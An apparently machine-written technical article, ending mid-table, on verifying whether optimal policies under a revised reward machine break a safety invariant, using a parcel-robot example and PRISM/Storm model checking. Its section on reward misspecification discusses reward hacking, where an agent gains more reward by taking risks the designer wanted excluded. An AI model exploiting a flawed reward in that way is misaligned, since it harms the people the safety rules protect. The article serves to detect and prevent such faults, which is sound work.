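# Checking whether reward-optimal policies under a revised reward machine violate safety invariants

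## Why can a revised reward machine be consistent with a safety invariant and still reward breaking it?

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that gives out numbers as an agent (such as a robot's controller) acts in its environment, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make their total as large as possible. A reward machine is a reward function written as a small automaton. It tracks the agent's progress through a task and rewards that progress, so the same action may be rewarded late in the task but not at the start. Designers often revise these machines, usually because the agent learns too slowly or does the task in an undesirable way. They may then check that the agent can still finish the task without breaking any safety rule. Even if it can, and the machine gives no reward for any run that breaks a rule, the behaviour with the highest average reward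 may still break one occasionally.

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues argued that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner, which can use it to split a task into parts. In their first example, an agent in a grid of rooms has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on decorations, which break. The machine gives a reward of 1 for the delivery, but if a decoration breaks first, it moves to a state from which no further reward is possible. They count safety constraints among the things a reward machine can express, and this machine expresses one by withholding further reward. Whether that is enough depends on what else the machine rewards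 and on how random the environment is.

### Terms

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions and probabilities for the next state after each action. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. If the robot chooses "east" in one of these squares, it moves east with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. A learning agent usually does not know these probabilities, but anyone calculating in advance what the agent will do needs them.

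A policy is a rule for picking actions. It may pick at random, and its choice may depend on the whole run so far, where a run is the sequence of states and actions from the start. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses this broad definition, treating a policy as a function from finite runs to probability distributions over actions. For example, "toss a coin at the depot and take the long road on heads" is a policy. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines how the run unfolds, so every event has a definite probability.

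A simple reward machine, as defined in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), consists of a finite set of states U, an initial state u₀, a set F of terminal states, and two functions, δᵤ and δᵣ. A separate labelling function turns each step in the environment into a set of events σ, such as "coffee" or "office". When a machine in state u reads σ, it moves to state δᵤ(u, σ) and gives a reward of δᵣ(u, σ). For example, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 if the machine is in its "has coffee" state and 0 if it is not. *Using Reward Machines* instead attaches the reward to the pair of machine states before and after a transition. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does the same and also marks one state as accepting and one as rejecting. Nothing below depends on these differences, but it does matter that the machine's memory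 is finite, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. Pairing the environment's state with the machine's gives an ordinary MDP again, the product MDP, in which the reward depends only on the current state and step.

A safety invariant is a condition that must hold at every step of a run, such as "the robot is not in the closed zone". A single bad step breaks it for the whole run, whatever the robot does afterwards. A goal such as "the parcel arrives eventually" is different, because no finite delay proves that it has failed. The violation probability of a policy is the probability that a run under that policy ever breaks the invariant. For example, a policy that sends the robot through the closed zone in one run out of ten has violation probability 0.1. A policy keeps the invariant when its violation probability is 0.

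Total reward is the expected sum of all rewards in a run. A policy that earns 10 in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the tenth has total reward 9. Discounted reward is the same sum, but with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at step 2 counts as 8.1. A policy is optimal if its expected reward from the initial state equals V*, the maximum that any policy can reach. If one road earns 10 and the other 9, V* is 10 and taking the first road is optimal. The values below are all total rewards. Discounting favours quick routes and can change the comparison.

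### A robot with a parcel

A robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a customer without ever entering a closed zone, which is the safety invariant. It chooses between two routes when it sets out. The long route takes 4 steps and always avoids the zone. The short route takes 2 steps, and on the second step the robot either enters the zone, with probability 0.1, or delivers the parcel.

The original reward machine has three states: under way, delivered, and zone entered. It gives a reward of 10 when it moves from "under way" to "delivered". Once the robot has entered the zone, the machine gives no reward, even if the parcel is delivered. The long route therefore yields 10 and the short route 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a reward-maximising agent takes the long route, as the designer intended.

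Suppose now that someone finds the deliveries too slow and adds a bonus b for any delivery within 2 steps. The revised machine has to split its "under way" state by the number of steps taken (none, one, or more), which a finite automaton can easily do. It treats the closed zone exactly as before. The long route still earns 10, because 4 steps are too many for the bonus. The short route now earns 0.9(10 + b), and this is more than 10 once

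b > 10/0.9 − 10 = 10/9 ≈ 1.11.

| | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to delivery | 4 | 2 |
| Violation probability | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total reward, original machine | 10 | 9 |
| Total reward, b = 1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Total reward, b = 2 | 10 | 10.8 |

With b = 2, the robot gets its highest expected reward, 10.8, by taking the short route, so the optimal policy enters the closed zone in one run out of ten. A run that enters the zone earns 0 in total, less than any completed delivery. But the other nine runs earn 12 each, and the extra 2 from each adds up to 18, more than the 10 that the robot forgoes in the tenth.

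The same holds for any safe reward R and any risk p between 0 and 1. The risky route wins when (1 − p)(R + b) > R, or equivalently when b > pR/(1 − p). If the short route led into the zone only once in a thousand runs, a bonus of just over 0.01 on a delivery worth 10 would make it optimal. A careless revision can therefore most easily make small risks worth taking, and these are also the hardest to notice. When the reward is withheld for entering the zone, the robot loses the reward it could have had by the safe route. That loss is finite, so a large enough bonus for success will outweigh it. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on overriding an agent's unsafe actions during training, similarly warns that when methods penalise unsafe behaviour, constraints that hold only in expectation do not guarantee that unsafe events never occur.

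### Three questions that are easy to run together

Someone who inspects a revised machine for safety could be asking any of the following:

1. Consistency: does some policy complete the task and keep the invariant?
2. Paid violations: does the machine pay any run that breaks the invariant?
3. Safety of the optimum: does an optimal policy ever break the invariant?

It is tempting to think that good answers to the questions about consistency and paid violations settle the safety of the optimum. After all, there is a safe way to do the job, and there is no money in the unsafe way. The parcel robot shows that this does not follow. Take the revision with b = 1 and the revision with b = 2. In both cases the long route completes the task safely, so the machine and the invariant are consistent. In both cases every run through the zone earns 0, so there are no paid violations. With b = 1 the only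 optimal policy is the long route, and with b = 2 it is the short one. Since the same pair of answers goes with a safe optimum in one case and an unsafe optimum in the other, no argument from that pair alone can be valid. (At b = 10/9 exactly, the routes tie and both are optimal, which is a complication of its own.)

A consistency check cannot show whether a revised reward machine rewards breaking the invariant, because it ignores the size of the rewards. Consistency depends on what the environment allows and what counts as finishing the task. A revision that changes only reward values therefore cannot change the result of the check, even if the new values strongly favor breaking the invariant.

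Asking whether violations are rewarded means checking the reward of one run at a time, but the robot chooses a route, and chance determines which run results. If every action had a certain outcome, the inference would be sound. Each route would lead to a single run, a run through the zone would earn 0, and any policy with some probability of producing that run would do worse than the long route, which earns 10. When outcomes are uncertain, the same action can lead to either the highest-reward run or the forbidden one.

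A reward machine can also reward a violation without making the optimal policy unsafe. Suppose the original machine still gave a reward of 3 for a parcel that arrives through the closed zone, and that the robot always delivered the parcel. The short route would then yield 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, which is still less than the long route yields. A designer may have other good reasons to object to a machine that rewards violations.

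The standard queries of probabilistic model checking don't single out the optimal policies either. Probabilistic model checking is the automatic calculation of probabilities and expected rewards from a model such as an MDP. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish two uses of it: verification, which checks whether a property holds under every policy, and synthesis, which looks for a policy under which it holds. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, likewise describes the standard queries as covering all policies or checking whether a suitable one exists. For the parcel robot, the highest violation probability over all policies is 0.1 and the lowest is 0, and neither number depends on b. Requiring every policy to be safe therefore rejects both the harmless original machine and the harmful revision, because some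 policy takes the short route, while requiring only that some policy be safe accepts both. To tell the machines apart, a query must cover only the optimal policies, so the reward must first be used to determine which policies those are.

### How much risk a reward will accept

There is a useful way to read the threshold of 10/9 backwards, as a statement about the machine's appetite for risk. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose it as one of eight sanity checks that a designer can apply to a reward function without reference to any learning algorithm. Take a bad outcome A, a safe default B and a good outcome C, with total rewards G(A) < G(B) < G(C), and find the probability p at which

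G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A).

At this point the default and the gamble have equal expected reward, and the designer can ask whether a sensible person would also be indifferent between them. For the parcel robot, A is entering the zone, B is the long route and C is a quick delivery, so 10 = p(10 + b) and p = 10/(10 + b). With b = 2, p is 5/6. The short route therefore has the higher expected reward under the revised machine as long as the chance of entering the zone is below one in six, and the actual chance is one in ten. With b = 0, p is 1, so no risk of entering the zone was worth taking under the original machine, but any bonus above zero makes some risk worthwhile. Whether the optimal policy then becomes unsafe depends on whether the environment offers a good enough gamble, so nobody can tell from the machine alone.

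Knox and colleagues applied the test to published reward functions for self-driving cars, with A a crash halfway to the destination, B a car that stays parked and C a successful trip. Nine reward functions came with enough information for the calculation. Seven of them scored the crash above staying parked. The other two ranked those outcomes correctly, but their indifference points were also poor. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper's estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager would score at least as well on average by driving as by staying parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is rough, and one of the nine functions came from a racing game, where a small penalty for crashing makes sense. Still, the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error,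 and the people who wrote these functions were specialists who presumably did not want crashes.

### Where the problem belongs

This kind of fault is called reward misspecification. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as a proxy reward that fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. If the parcel robot's designer cares about the closed zone before anything else, the long route ranks above the short one, and the machine with b = 2 reverses that order. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recounts a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues, in which misspecified rewards have misweighting, ontological or scope errors. The bonus looks most like misweighting, because the machine includes speed, delivery and the closed zone, but in the wrong proportions.

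Researchers often call the resulting behaviour reward hacking, but formal definitions of the term vary in how closely they track whether the optimal policy is safe. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some policy strictly above another that is strictly better by the true reward. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, this does not tell us whether training will produce a good policy. For example, if the robot could also wait in the depot forever, the original parcel machine would give 0 for waiting, which is safe, and 9 for the short route, which is unsafe. By a safety-first standard, the machine ranks the worse policy higher and so counts as hackable, even though its optimal policy is safe. A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), comes closer. It requires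 the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts as hacking any case where the proxy's optimal policy does worse than the reference policy by the true reward. If the long route is the reference policy and the true reward reflects the invariant, this comparison is very nearly the same as asking whether the optimal policy is safe.

The word "hacking" is slightly unfair. Knox and colleagues object that it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward function, and the robot that takes the short route for 10.8 has made no mistake.

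### Who would run the check, and when

The natural person to run the check is whoever has just changed the reward machine, before training starts. Revisions are common enough to make this worthwhile. Knox and colleagues asked research groups how they had arrived at the reward functions in their driving papers, and all eight groups that answered had adjusted weights or attributes by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them.

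Language models now do some of this work. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a model rewrites a reward function after seeing the success rate, the mean reward and a diagnosis of what went wrong. On one small grid task with a key and a door, the success rate rose from 29% to 99%, and one of the revisions along the way increased the bonuses. *MLREF* (2026) describes a system that revises reward functions module by module, also using feedback from training. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) applies language models to reward machines. One model writes the machine and a second criticises it over several rounds, with a human stepping in where necessary. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the initial rewards led the agent to grasp an object but not move it to its destination. A human sensibly rescaled the rewards for certain events and left the events unchanged, which is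 a kind of revision that a consistency check cannot detect.

Training feedback can miss violations that a calculation on the model would find. If the parcel robot learned the short route under the revised machine, its mean reward would rise from 10 to 10.8, so the revision would look successful. The success rate would fall to 90%, which an attentive designer would notice. But if the risk were one in a thousand, the success rate would be 99.9%, and a trial of 1,000 deliveries would have a better than one in three chance of passing without a violation. A calculation would find the same risk without running the robot, but it requires an MDP with known probabilities and an invariant written in a form that a program can evaluate. The only other input is the reward machine, whose states and rewards are already explicit. Creus Castanver and colleagues suggest that future systems could use formal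 verification to correct the reward machines they generate.

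## How does a model checker find the best-paid policy and test it?

The parcel robot's product MDP records the robot's position and the reward machine's current state. To check the invariant, the model must also record whether the robot has already entered the closed zone. A model checker can then compute the highest expected reward in this extended model, return a policy that achieves it, and calculate how often that policy violates the invariant.

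PRISM and Storm are two widely used tools for this. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) count both among the mature general-purpose model checkers, and describe a shift in the field from verifying fixed systems towards computing policies for them. PRISM, now at version 4.10.1, has its own modelling language, which Storm can also read. Stormvogel, a Python library built around Storm, lets users describe their models in Python instead.

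### Three parts, one model

The environment is an MDP with a set S of states, each labeled with the set of relevant facts that hold there. The parcel robot's environment needs seven states: the depot, three points on the long route (road 1, road 2 and road 3), one point halfway along the short route (the lane), the closed zone, and the customer. The zone has the label "zone", the customer has the label "customer", and the other five have an empty label. A robot that enters the zone can still deliver the parcel, so one more step leads from the zone to the customer.

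The next component is the monitor, a small automaton that reads the same labels and records whether the invariant has failed. For the closed zone it needs only two states, "ok" and "broken". It moves from ok to broken when it reads "zone". The broken state is absorbing, which means the monitor stays there whatever it reads afterwards. This matches the formal definition of a safety property that *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses: every infinite run that violates the property has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates it. The monitor enters its absorbing state at the end of the shortest such beginning.

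With the monitor in place, the violation probability is the probability of ever reaching "broken", which takes little computation. In their 2022 overview, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the general complexity of checking an MDP as polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For plain reachability and invariance, it is only linear in the length of the formula. A rule that depends on the order of events, such as "never enter the yard before the gate has closed", needs a monitor with more states, but the model checker still computes the probability of reaching the absorbing "broken" state.

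The monitor should record zone entry separately, even though the parcel machine already has a state for "zone entered", because the reward machine itself may be at fault. If someone later merged that state with another to simplify the machine, a check that relied on it would miss the violations. The monitor is defined by the invariant, so it should stay the same through every revision of the reward machine.

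Now the three parts have to run in step. Write a state of the product as (s, u, q), where s is the environment's state, u the reward machine's and q the monitor's. Let δ_Q be the monitor's transition function, and let L(s′) be the label of the state that the robot enters. Then the probability of moving from one product state to another under action a is

P×((s, u, q), a, (s′, u′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)) and q′ = δ_Q(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

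The reward for this step is δᵣ(u, L(s′)), the same as in the reward machine. The initial state is (s₀, u₀, δ_Q(q₀, L(s₀))), so a run that starts inside the zone counts as a violation from the start. All the randomness comes from the environment. Once s′ is drawn, u′ and q′ are fixed, so the probabilities leaving each state still add up to 1. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for one automaton, and extends the product to include one automaton for each property in a query.

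A lemma in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) shows that every finite MDP with a reward machine has an equivalent ordinary MDP of this kind, so all standard MDP algorithms apply unchanged.

### Which label does the machine read?

Papers differ on which state's label the machine reads at each step, and the difference can reverse the verdict. The rule above uses the label of the state the robot enters. Kazemi and colleagues define a product in which the machine reads the label of the state the robot leaves. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) adds a dummy step before the start of every run so that the initial state's label also moves the machine.

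In the parcel machine with b = 2, the dummy step reads the depot's empty label and moves the machine from "no steps" to "one step" before the robot has gone anywhere. When the robot arrives by the short route, the machine has already counted to "late" and gives 10 instead of 12. The short route is then worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the optimal policy takes the long route and the check wrongly passes a harmful revision as safe. Reading the label of the state left behind has the same effect, and it also delays the reward by a step, which matters under discounting. All of these conventions are valid, but a machine written for one has a different meaning under another, and the difference shows up in machines that count steps.

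### How large the product gets

The product has at most |S| · |U| · |Q| states. The revised parcel machine has five states (no steps, one step, late, done and dead), so the bound is 7 · 5 · 2 = 70. The bound grows when the automata need more states to track history. A bonus for delivery within 200 steps instead of 2 would need about 200 counting states. Ten invariants with a two-state monitor each would multiply the bound by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but a single two-state monitor is enough if it only matters whether any of the ten has failed.

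Most of these combinations never occur. For example, the robot can't be in the depot while the machine is in "late" and the monitor is in "broken". Kazemi and colleagues keep only the states that some run can reach from the initial one, and tools build the product the same way. According to Volk and colleagues, Stormvogel starts from the initial state, follows every available action, adds each new state it reaches, and stops when it finds no more. The search would never end on a model with an unbounded counter, so Stormvogel also caps the number of states.

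For the parcel robot, the search ends after eight states:

| Product state | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (depot, no steps, ok) | long | (road 1, one step, ok) | 0 |
| (depot, no steps, ok) | short | (lane, one step, ok) | 0 |
| (road 1, one step, ok) | go | (road 2, late, ok) | 0 |
| (road 2, late, ok) | go | (road 3, late, ok) | 0 |
| (road 3, late, ok) | go | (customer, done, ok) | 10 |
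| (lane, one step, ok) | go | with probability 0.9: (customer, done, ok) | 10 + b |
| | | with probability 0.1: (zone, dead, broken) | 0 |
| (zone, dead, broken) | go | (customer, dead, broken) | 0 |
| (customer, done, ok) | stay | the same state | 0 |
| (customer, dead, broken) | stay | the same state | 0 |

The customer's location appears twice, once for parcels that came by a permitted route and once for parcels that came through the zone. Both are the same place on the map, so the location alone does not show which route a parcel took.

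### Why a policy without memory is enough

A memoryless policy chooses an action based only on the current state. In the product, that state includes the states of the machine and the monitor, so the action can depend on the past as far as the two automata record it. To follow such a policy in the real environment, the robot keeps a copy of both automata, updates them after every step, and looks up the action for the current combination of environment, machine and monitor states. Kazemi and colleagues describe this as a finite-memory policy, in which the automaton's states are the memory and the policy on the product is a table that gives an action for each pair of environment state and memory state.

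The memory can change which move is best. In the toy example in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, an agent has to fetch an access card before it can use a laundry machine, so the best move from the same square depends on whether it already has the card. The parcel robot makes its only decision in the depot, before anything has happened. If it could also turn off towards the zone at a later crossroads, and traffic sometimes delayed it on the way to that crossroads, its best choice there could depend on the machine's state. The shortcut may still earn the bonus and be worth the risk if the machine has counted one step, but it can only reduce the reward if the machine is in "late". The product has separate states for these situations, so a memoryless policy can turn off in one and drive straight on in the other.

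At this stage, the model checker needs to consider only memoryless policies without randomness. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that such policies reach the optimum for the expected reward collected on the way to a target, and Kazemi and colleagues state the same for discounted reward on the product. A finite product has only finitely many such policies, and the parcel robot has two.

### The product in PRISM and in Stormvogel

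In the PRISM language, a model consists of variables and of commands that change them. Each command has an action name in square brackets, a condition under which the action is available, and the possible updates with their probabilities. A prime marks the new value of a variable. The whole parcel example fits into one module:

```
mdp
const double b;      // bonus for delivery within 2 steps

// next state of the reward machine after reading ...
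formula tick   = rm<2  ? rm+1 : rm;   // an empty label
formula arrive = rm<=2 ? 3 : rm;      // "customer"
formula enter  = rm<=2 ? 4 : rm;      // "zone"

// reward for reading "customer"
formula pay = rm<=1 ? 10+b : (rm=2 ? 10 : 0);

module parcel
  at : [0..6] init 0;  // 0 depot, 1-3 road, 4 lane, 5 zone, 6 customer
  rm : [0..4] init 0;  // 0 no steps, 1 one step, 2 late, 3 done, 4 dead
  broken : bool init false;

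  [long]  at=0 -> (at'=1) & (rm'=tick);
  [short] at=0 -> (at'=4) & (rm'=tick);
  [go]    at=1 | at=2 -> (at'=at+1) & (rm'=tick);
  [go]    at=3 -> (at'=6) & (rm'=arrive);
  [go]    at=4 -> 0.9 : (at'=6) & (rm'=arrive)
                + 0.1 : (at'=5) & (rm'=enter) & (broken'=true);
  [go]    at=5 -> (at'=6) & (rm'=arrive);
  [stay]  at=6 -> true;
endmodule

label "violated" = broken;

rewards "pay"
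  [go] at=3 : pay;
  [go] at=4 : 0.9*pay;
  [go] at=5 : pay;
endrewards
```

The variable `at` holds the environment's state, `rm` holds the reward machine's and `broken` holds the monitor's. All three are in one module because an update in PRISM can use only the current values of variables, not the state another module is about to enter. A reward machine in a separate module would read its labels one step late, which would affect the bonus as described above.

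The rewards include a factor of 0.9 because PRISM's notation, as described in *Costs and rewards*, lets a reward depend on the state and the action but not on where the step leads. In the parcel machine, the same action from the lane earns 10 + b if the robot arrives and nothing if it enters the zone, so the model uses the average, 0.9(10 + b). This leaves the expected reward of every policy unchanged, though it hides the spread between good and bad runs. Storm's *Building MDPs* shows an alternative in a small model of a student deciding whether to study. It attaches the reward of 100 for passing to a "pass test" state that every run leaves after one step, so no run can collect the reward twice.

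A newer file format avoids the problem. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for finished models that can also attach a reward to a single outcome of an action. PRISM can read and write it from version 4.10 and Storm from version 1.12, so a designer can build the product once and run the check in both.

In Stormvogel, the user supplies a function that takes a state and an action and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. For a product this function is almost a transcription of the formal rule:

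```
def delta(x, a):
    s, u, q = x
    return [(p, (t, machine(u, label(t)), monitor(q, label(t))))
            for p, t in environment(s, a)]
```

Here `environment` lists the places the robot may reach and the probability of each, and `machine` and `monitor` each return the next state of their automaton. Revising the reward machine requires replacing only `machine` and the rewards.

A monitor must never remove a move from the model, because this could make the check worthless without producing an error message. In Storm's *Parallel composition*, a robot on a grid runs in step with a counter that permits the move "right" only while the count is below two. When the counter is full, the move disappears from the combined model. This is a good way to model a robot with a limited supply of something, but it is wrong for a monitor. If a monitor had no transition for "zone" and the model dropped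 the action as a result, the short route would vanish from the product and every remaining policy would be safe. Baier and colleagues' definition of a deterministic automaton rules this out by requiring exactly one next state for every state and symbol.

### Computing the highest expected reward

Let V(x) be the most that any policy can still earn from product state x. These values satisfy the Bellman equations, one for each state:

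V(x) = maxₐ Σ P×(x, a, x′) · [R×(x, a, x′) + V(x′)],

where the sum runs over all next states x′ and R× is the reward of the step. In words, the best that one can do from x is to take the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and best continuation, averaged over the outcomes.

For the parcel robot with b = 2, we can solve the value equations by hand, working backwards. Both customer states have value 0 because nothing more happens there, and the zone also has value 0. Road 3 has value 10, so roads 2 and 1 do too. The lane has value 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 0 = 10.8. The depot's value is the larger of 10 and 10.8, so V* = 10.8.

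Once the robot reaches the customer, it stays there forever and earns no reward, so the equation for that state is V = 0 + V, which any number solves, not just 0. For total reward, a solver therefore has to find the states from which no reward is reachable and set their values to 0 before it begins.

Larger models need an algorithm, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues list three standard ones. Value iteration starts with 0 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equations. After k rounds, each value is the most reward the robot can collect within k steps. With the original machine (b = 0), the depot's value after one, two, three and four rounds is 0, 9, 9 and 10. Until the fourth round, the short route looks better because its reward is closer, so stopping earlier would produce the unsafe policy even though this machine's optimal policy is safe. Model checkers still mostly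 use value iteration because it handles large models best.

Policy iteration starts from some policy, computes the reward that policy earns, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. If it starts with the long route and b = 2, it calculates that the depot is worth 10 under this policy and that turning into the lane would yield 10.8. It switches to the lane, finds no further improvement, and stops.

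Linear programming turns each equation into inequalities. A state's value must be at least what each of its actions yields, and the solver looks for the smallest values that satisfy them all. For the depot, the inequalities are V ≥ 10 and V ≥ 10.8. Volk and colleagues include a short linear program of this kind for reachability probabilities. They say the method is popular because further constraints are easy to add, which is useful for combining reward with safety.

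The query itself also needs care. In PRISM one can write

```
R{"pay"}max=? [ F at=6 ]
```

for the highest expected reward up to the moment when the robot reaches the customer. Every run gets there, by whichever route, and the answer for b = 2 is 10.8. It would be natural to write `F rm=3` instead, for the reward up to a successful delivery. But PRISM's *Reward-based properties* defines this kind of reward as infinite whenever the run has a positive chance of missing the target. The short route misses it in one run out of ten, so its expected reward would be infinite, and so would the maximum, even under the original machine. The PRISM developers chose this definition deliberately. It makes sense when the reward measures time, since a run that never arrives keeps adding to the total. For a reward machine with a "dead" state, it makes the dangerous route look infinitely good.

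PRISM also requires non-negative rewards for such queries, so it can't directly handle a reward machine that gives the robot a negative reward for entering the zone. Adding a constant to every step's reward to make them all non-negative doesn't solve this, because longer runs would collect the constant more often.

### From the policy to its violation probability

Once the values are known, a best action in each state is one that attains the maximum in that state's Bellman equation. With b = 2, the best action in the depot is "short", and everywhere else only one action is available.

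For total reward, choosing actions that attain the maximum is not always enough. Suppose the robot could also wait in the depot. Under the original machine, "wait" attains the maximum, just like "long", because the long route is still worth 10 after a step of waiting. But a policy that always waits never leaves the depot and earns 0. The tool has to choose among the actions that attain the maximum so that the robot eventually collects the reward.

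PRISM and Storm can both return the policy along with the value. According to PRISM's *Strategies*, the `-exportstrat` switch writes either a list with one action per state or the model that remains once the policy has made every choice. Storm's *Step Three* gets the policy with the option `extract_scheduler=True`. Volk and colleagues warn that recording the policy takes extra time and that Storm doesn't offer it for every type of property.

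What remains after all choices have gone is a Markov chain, a model in which only chance determines the next state. It is usually called the induced chain. For the parcel robot with b = 2, it runs from the depot to the lane, and from there to the customer with probability 0.9 and into the zone with probability 0.1. The violation probability now follows from equations like Bellman's, but without a maximum. Let p(x) be the probability of ever reaching a broken state from x. It is 1 in broken states, 0 in states from which no broken state is reachable, and otherwise the average of p over the next states. So p(lane) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and p(depot) = 0.1. In PRISM, the query on the induced chain is

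```
P=? [ F "violated" ]
```

With b = 1, the tool returns the long route instead. The induced chain follows the three road states to the customer and no broken state is reachable, so the result is 0. The two revisions, which no consistency check could tell apart, now give different results.

Computing the expected reward on the induced chain as well can catch a mistake in extracting the policy, because the result should again equal V*. For example, if the tool had extracted a policy that makes the robot wait forever, the chain would show no safety violations, but its expected reward would be 0 instead of V*.

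### The same steps on a larger model

Volk and colleagues go through this procedure in their Storm tutorial, using a children's board game instead of a robot. In the Orchard game, the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees (four apples, four pears, four cherries and four plums) before a raven takes five steps to the orchard. Each round begins with a die roll. Four sides of the die show a fruit, and the players pick one piece of that kind if any is left. One side moves the raven. The last side shows a basket, which lets the players pick whatever they like. This choice is the only decision in the game.

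A small version with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states and 98 choices, where a choice is a state together with one of its actions. Storm's *Step One* reports 22,469 states and 29,349 choices for the full game. The variable ranges in the PRISM version allow 2 · 7 · 5⁴ · 6 = 52,500 combinations, so fewer than half can occur in play. In the tutorial, value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration took 0.24 seconds. Their winning probabilities differed by less than a millionth, which is too little to affect the choice of action unless two actions are nearly tied.

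The highest probability of winning is 0.5712 in the small game and 0.6314 in the full one. Storm also returns a policy that achieves it. At one point in the small game, for example, the die shows the basket and the players can take an apple or a cherry. One choice leads to a state with winning probability 19/24 ≈ 0.79 and the other to a state with 20/27 ≈ 0.74, so the policy takes the first. It chooses the maximum, as in the Bellman equation, with the probability of winning in place of reward.

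Volk and colleagues then compute the probability that the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives, which the winning policy was not meant to optimise. They apply that policy to the full game, form the induced chain, and get 0.7726. The highest probability that any policy can achieve is 0.9121. The winning policy falls short because the players need all four kinds of fruit to win, and a compact policy that the tutorial derives for winning uses the basket to take from the fullest tree. A player who wanted only to finish the cherries would use every basket on them.

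If the cherries stand for a safety condition, a query over all policies would return only the higher number, and finding the lower one requires checking the induced chain. The example has no reward machine, and picking cherries is a goal rather than an invariant, but a designer would run the same calculation on the product of environment, machine and monitor.

### What the answer proves

If the induced chain has a positive violation probability, at least one optimal policy can violate the invariant, and no further search can overturn that finding. The tool records this policy, so anyone can recompute its reward and violation probability from the chain.

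A result of 0 proves less, because it concerns only the policy that the tool returned, and other policies may also be optimal. The Orchard game has many optimal policies. Its rules treat the four fruits alike, so swapping apples and cherries throughout the policy that Storm returned gives another policy that wins with probability 0.6314. The new policy's chance of collecting all the cherries equals the old one's chance of collecting all the apples. This need not be 0.7726, because when two trees are equally full, the old policy has to pick one even though either choice gives the same chance of winning. Volk and colleagues remark that the policy Storm computes contains arbitrary choices, which make it hard to summarise. When the second property is a safety invariant, an arbitrary choice can also determine whether the check finds a violation.

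The parcel robot's two routes tie when b = 10/9. A tool that calculates with exact fractions computes the same value for both and might, for example, return whichever action comes first in the file. The revision then passes with a violation probability of 0 if "long" comes first, but fails with a probability of 0.1 if the two lines are swapped, even though the machine and the environment are the same.

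## How can one show that every optimal policy keeps the invariant?

When the parcel robot's two routes tie at b = 10/9, choosing between them at random is also optimal. A robot that tosses a fair coin in the depot still earns 10, and it enters the closed zone in one run out of twenty. By weighting the coin, an optimal policy can have any violation probability from 0 to 0.1, but testing a single policy measures only one of these.

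Theorists who need one definite optimal policy often fix a tie-breaking rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) numbers all possible outcome distributions in advance and picks the optimal policy whose distribution has the lowest number. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) assumes that the agent breaks ties in favour of the person who pays the bonuses. A learning algorithm follows neither rule. Its choice between two equally good routes may depend on its random starting values or on which route it tried first. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) therefore assumes the worst case. It requires every deterministic policy whose reward is less than ε below the optimum to use only permitted actions in the states it visits.

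A safety check needs the same caution about ties. Let V^π be the expected reward of policy π from the initial state. The number to compute is

p_max = max { probability that π ever breaks the invariant : V^π = V* },

where π ranges over all policies, including those that pick at random or remember the whole run. Every optimal policy keeps the invariant exactly when p_max = 0. The corresponding minimum, p_min, shows whether at least one optimal policy keeps it. At b = 10/9, p_max is 0.1 and p_min is 0. There are infinitely many optimal policies, so nobody can test them one at a time.

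### Compute, prune, maximise

The way round this is to remove everything that an optimal policy would never do and then look for the most dangerous behaviour in what is left. Recall that V(x) is the most that any policy can still earn from product state x. The action gap is the reward lost by taking action a in x and acting optimally afterwards:

gap(x, a) = V(x) − Σ P×(x, a, x′) · [R×(x, a, x′) + γV(x′)],

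with γ = 1 for total reward. No gap is negative, and in every state at least one action has gap 0. The method has three steps:

1. Compute V(x) for every product state.
2. Remove every action whose gap is above 0. The result is the pruned MDP.
3. Compute the highest probability, over all policies of the pruned MDP, of reaching a state in which the monitor is in "broken".

For the parcel robot, only the depot offers a choice:

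| Bonus b | V* | Gap of "long" | Gap of "short" | p_min | p_max |
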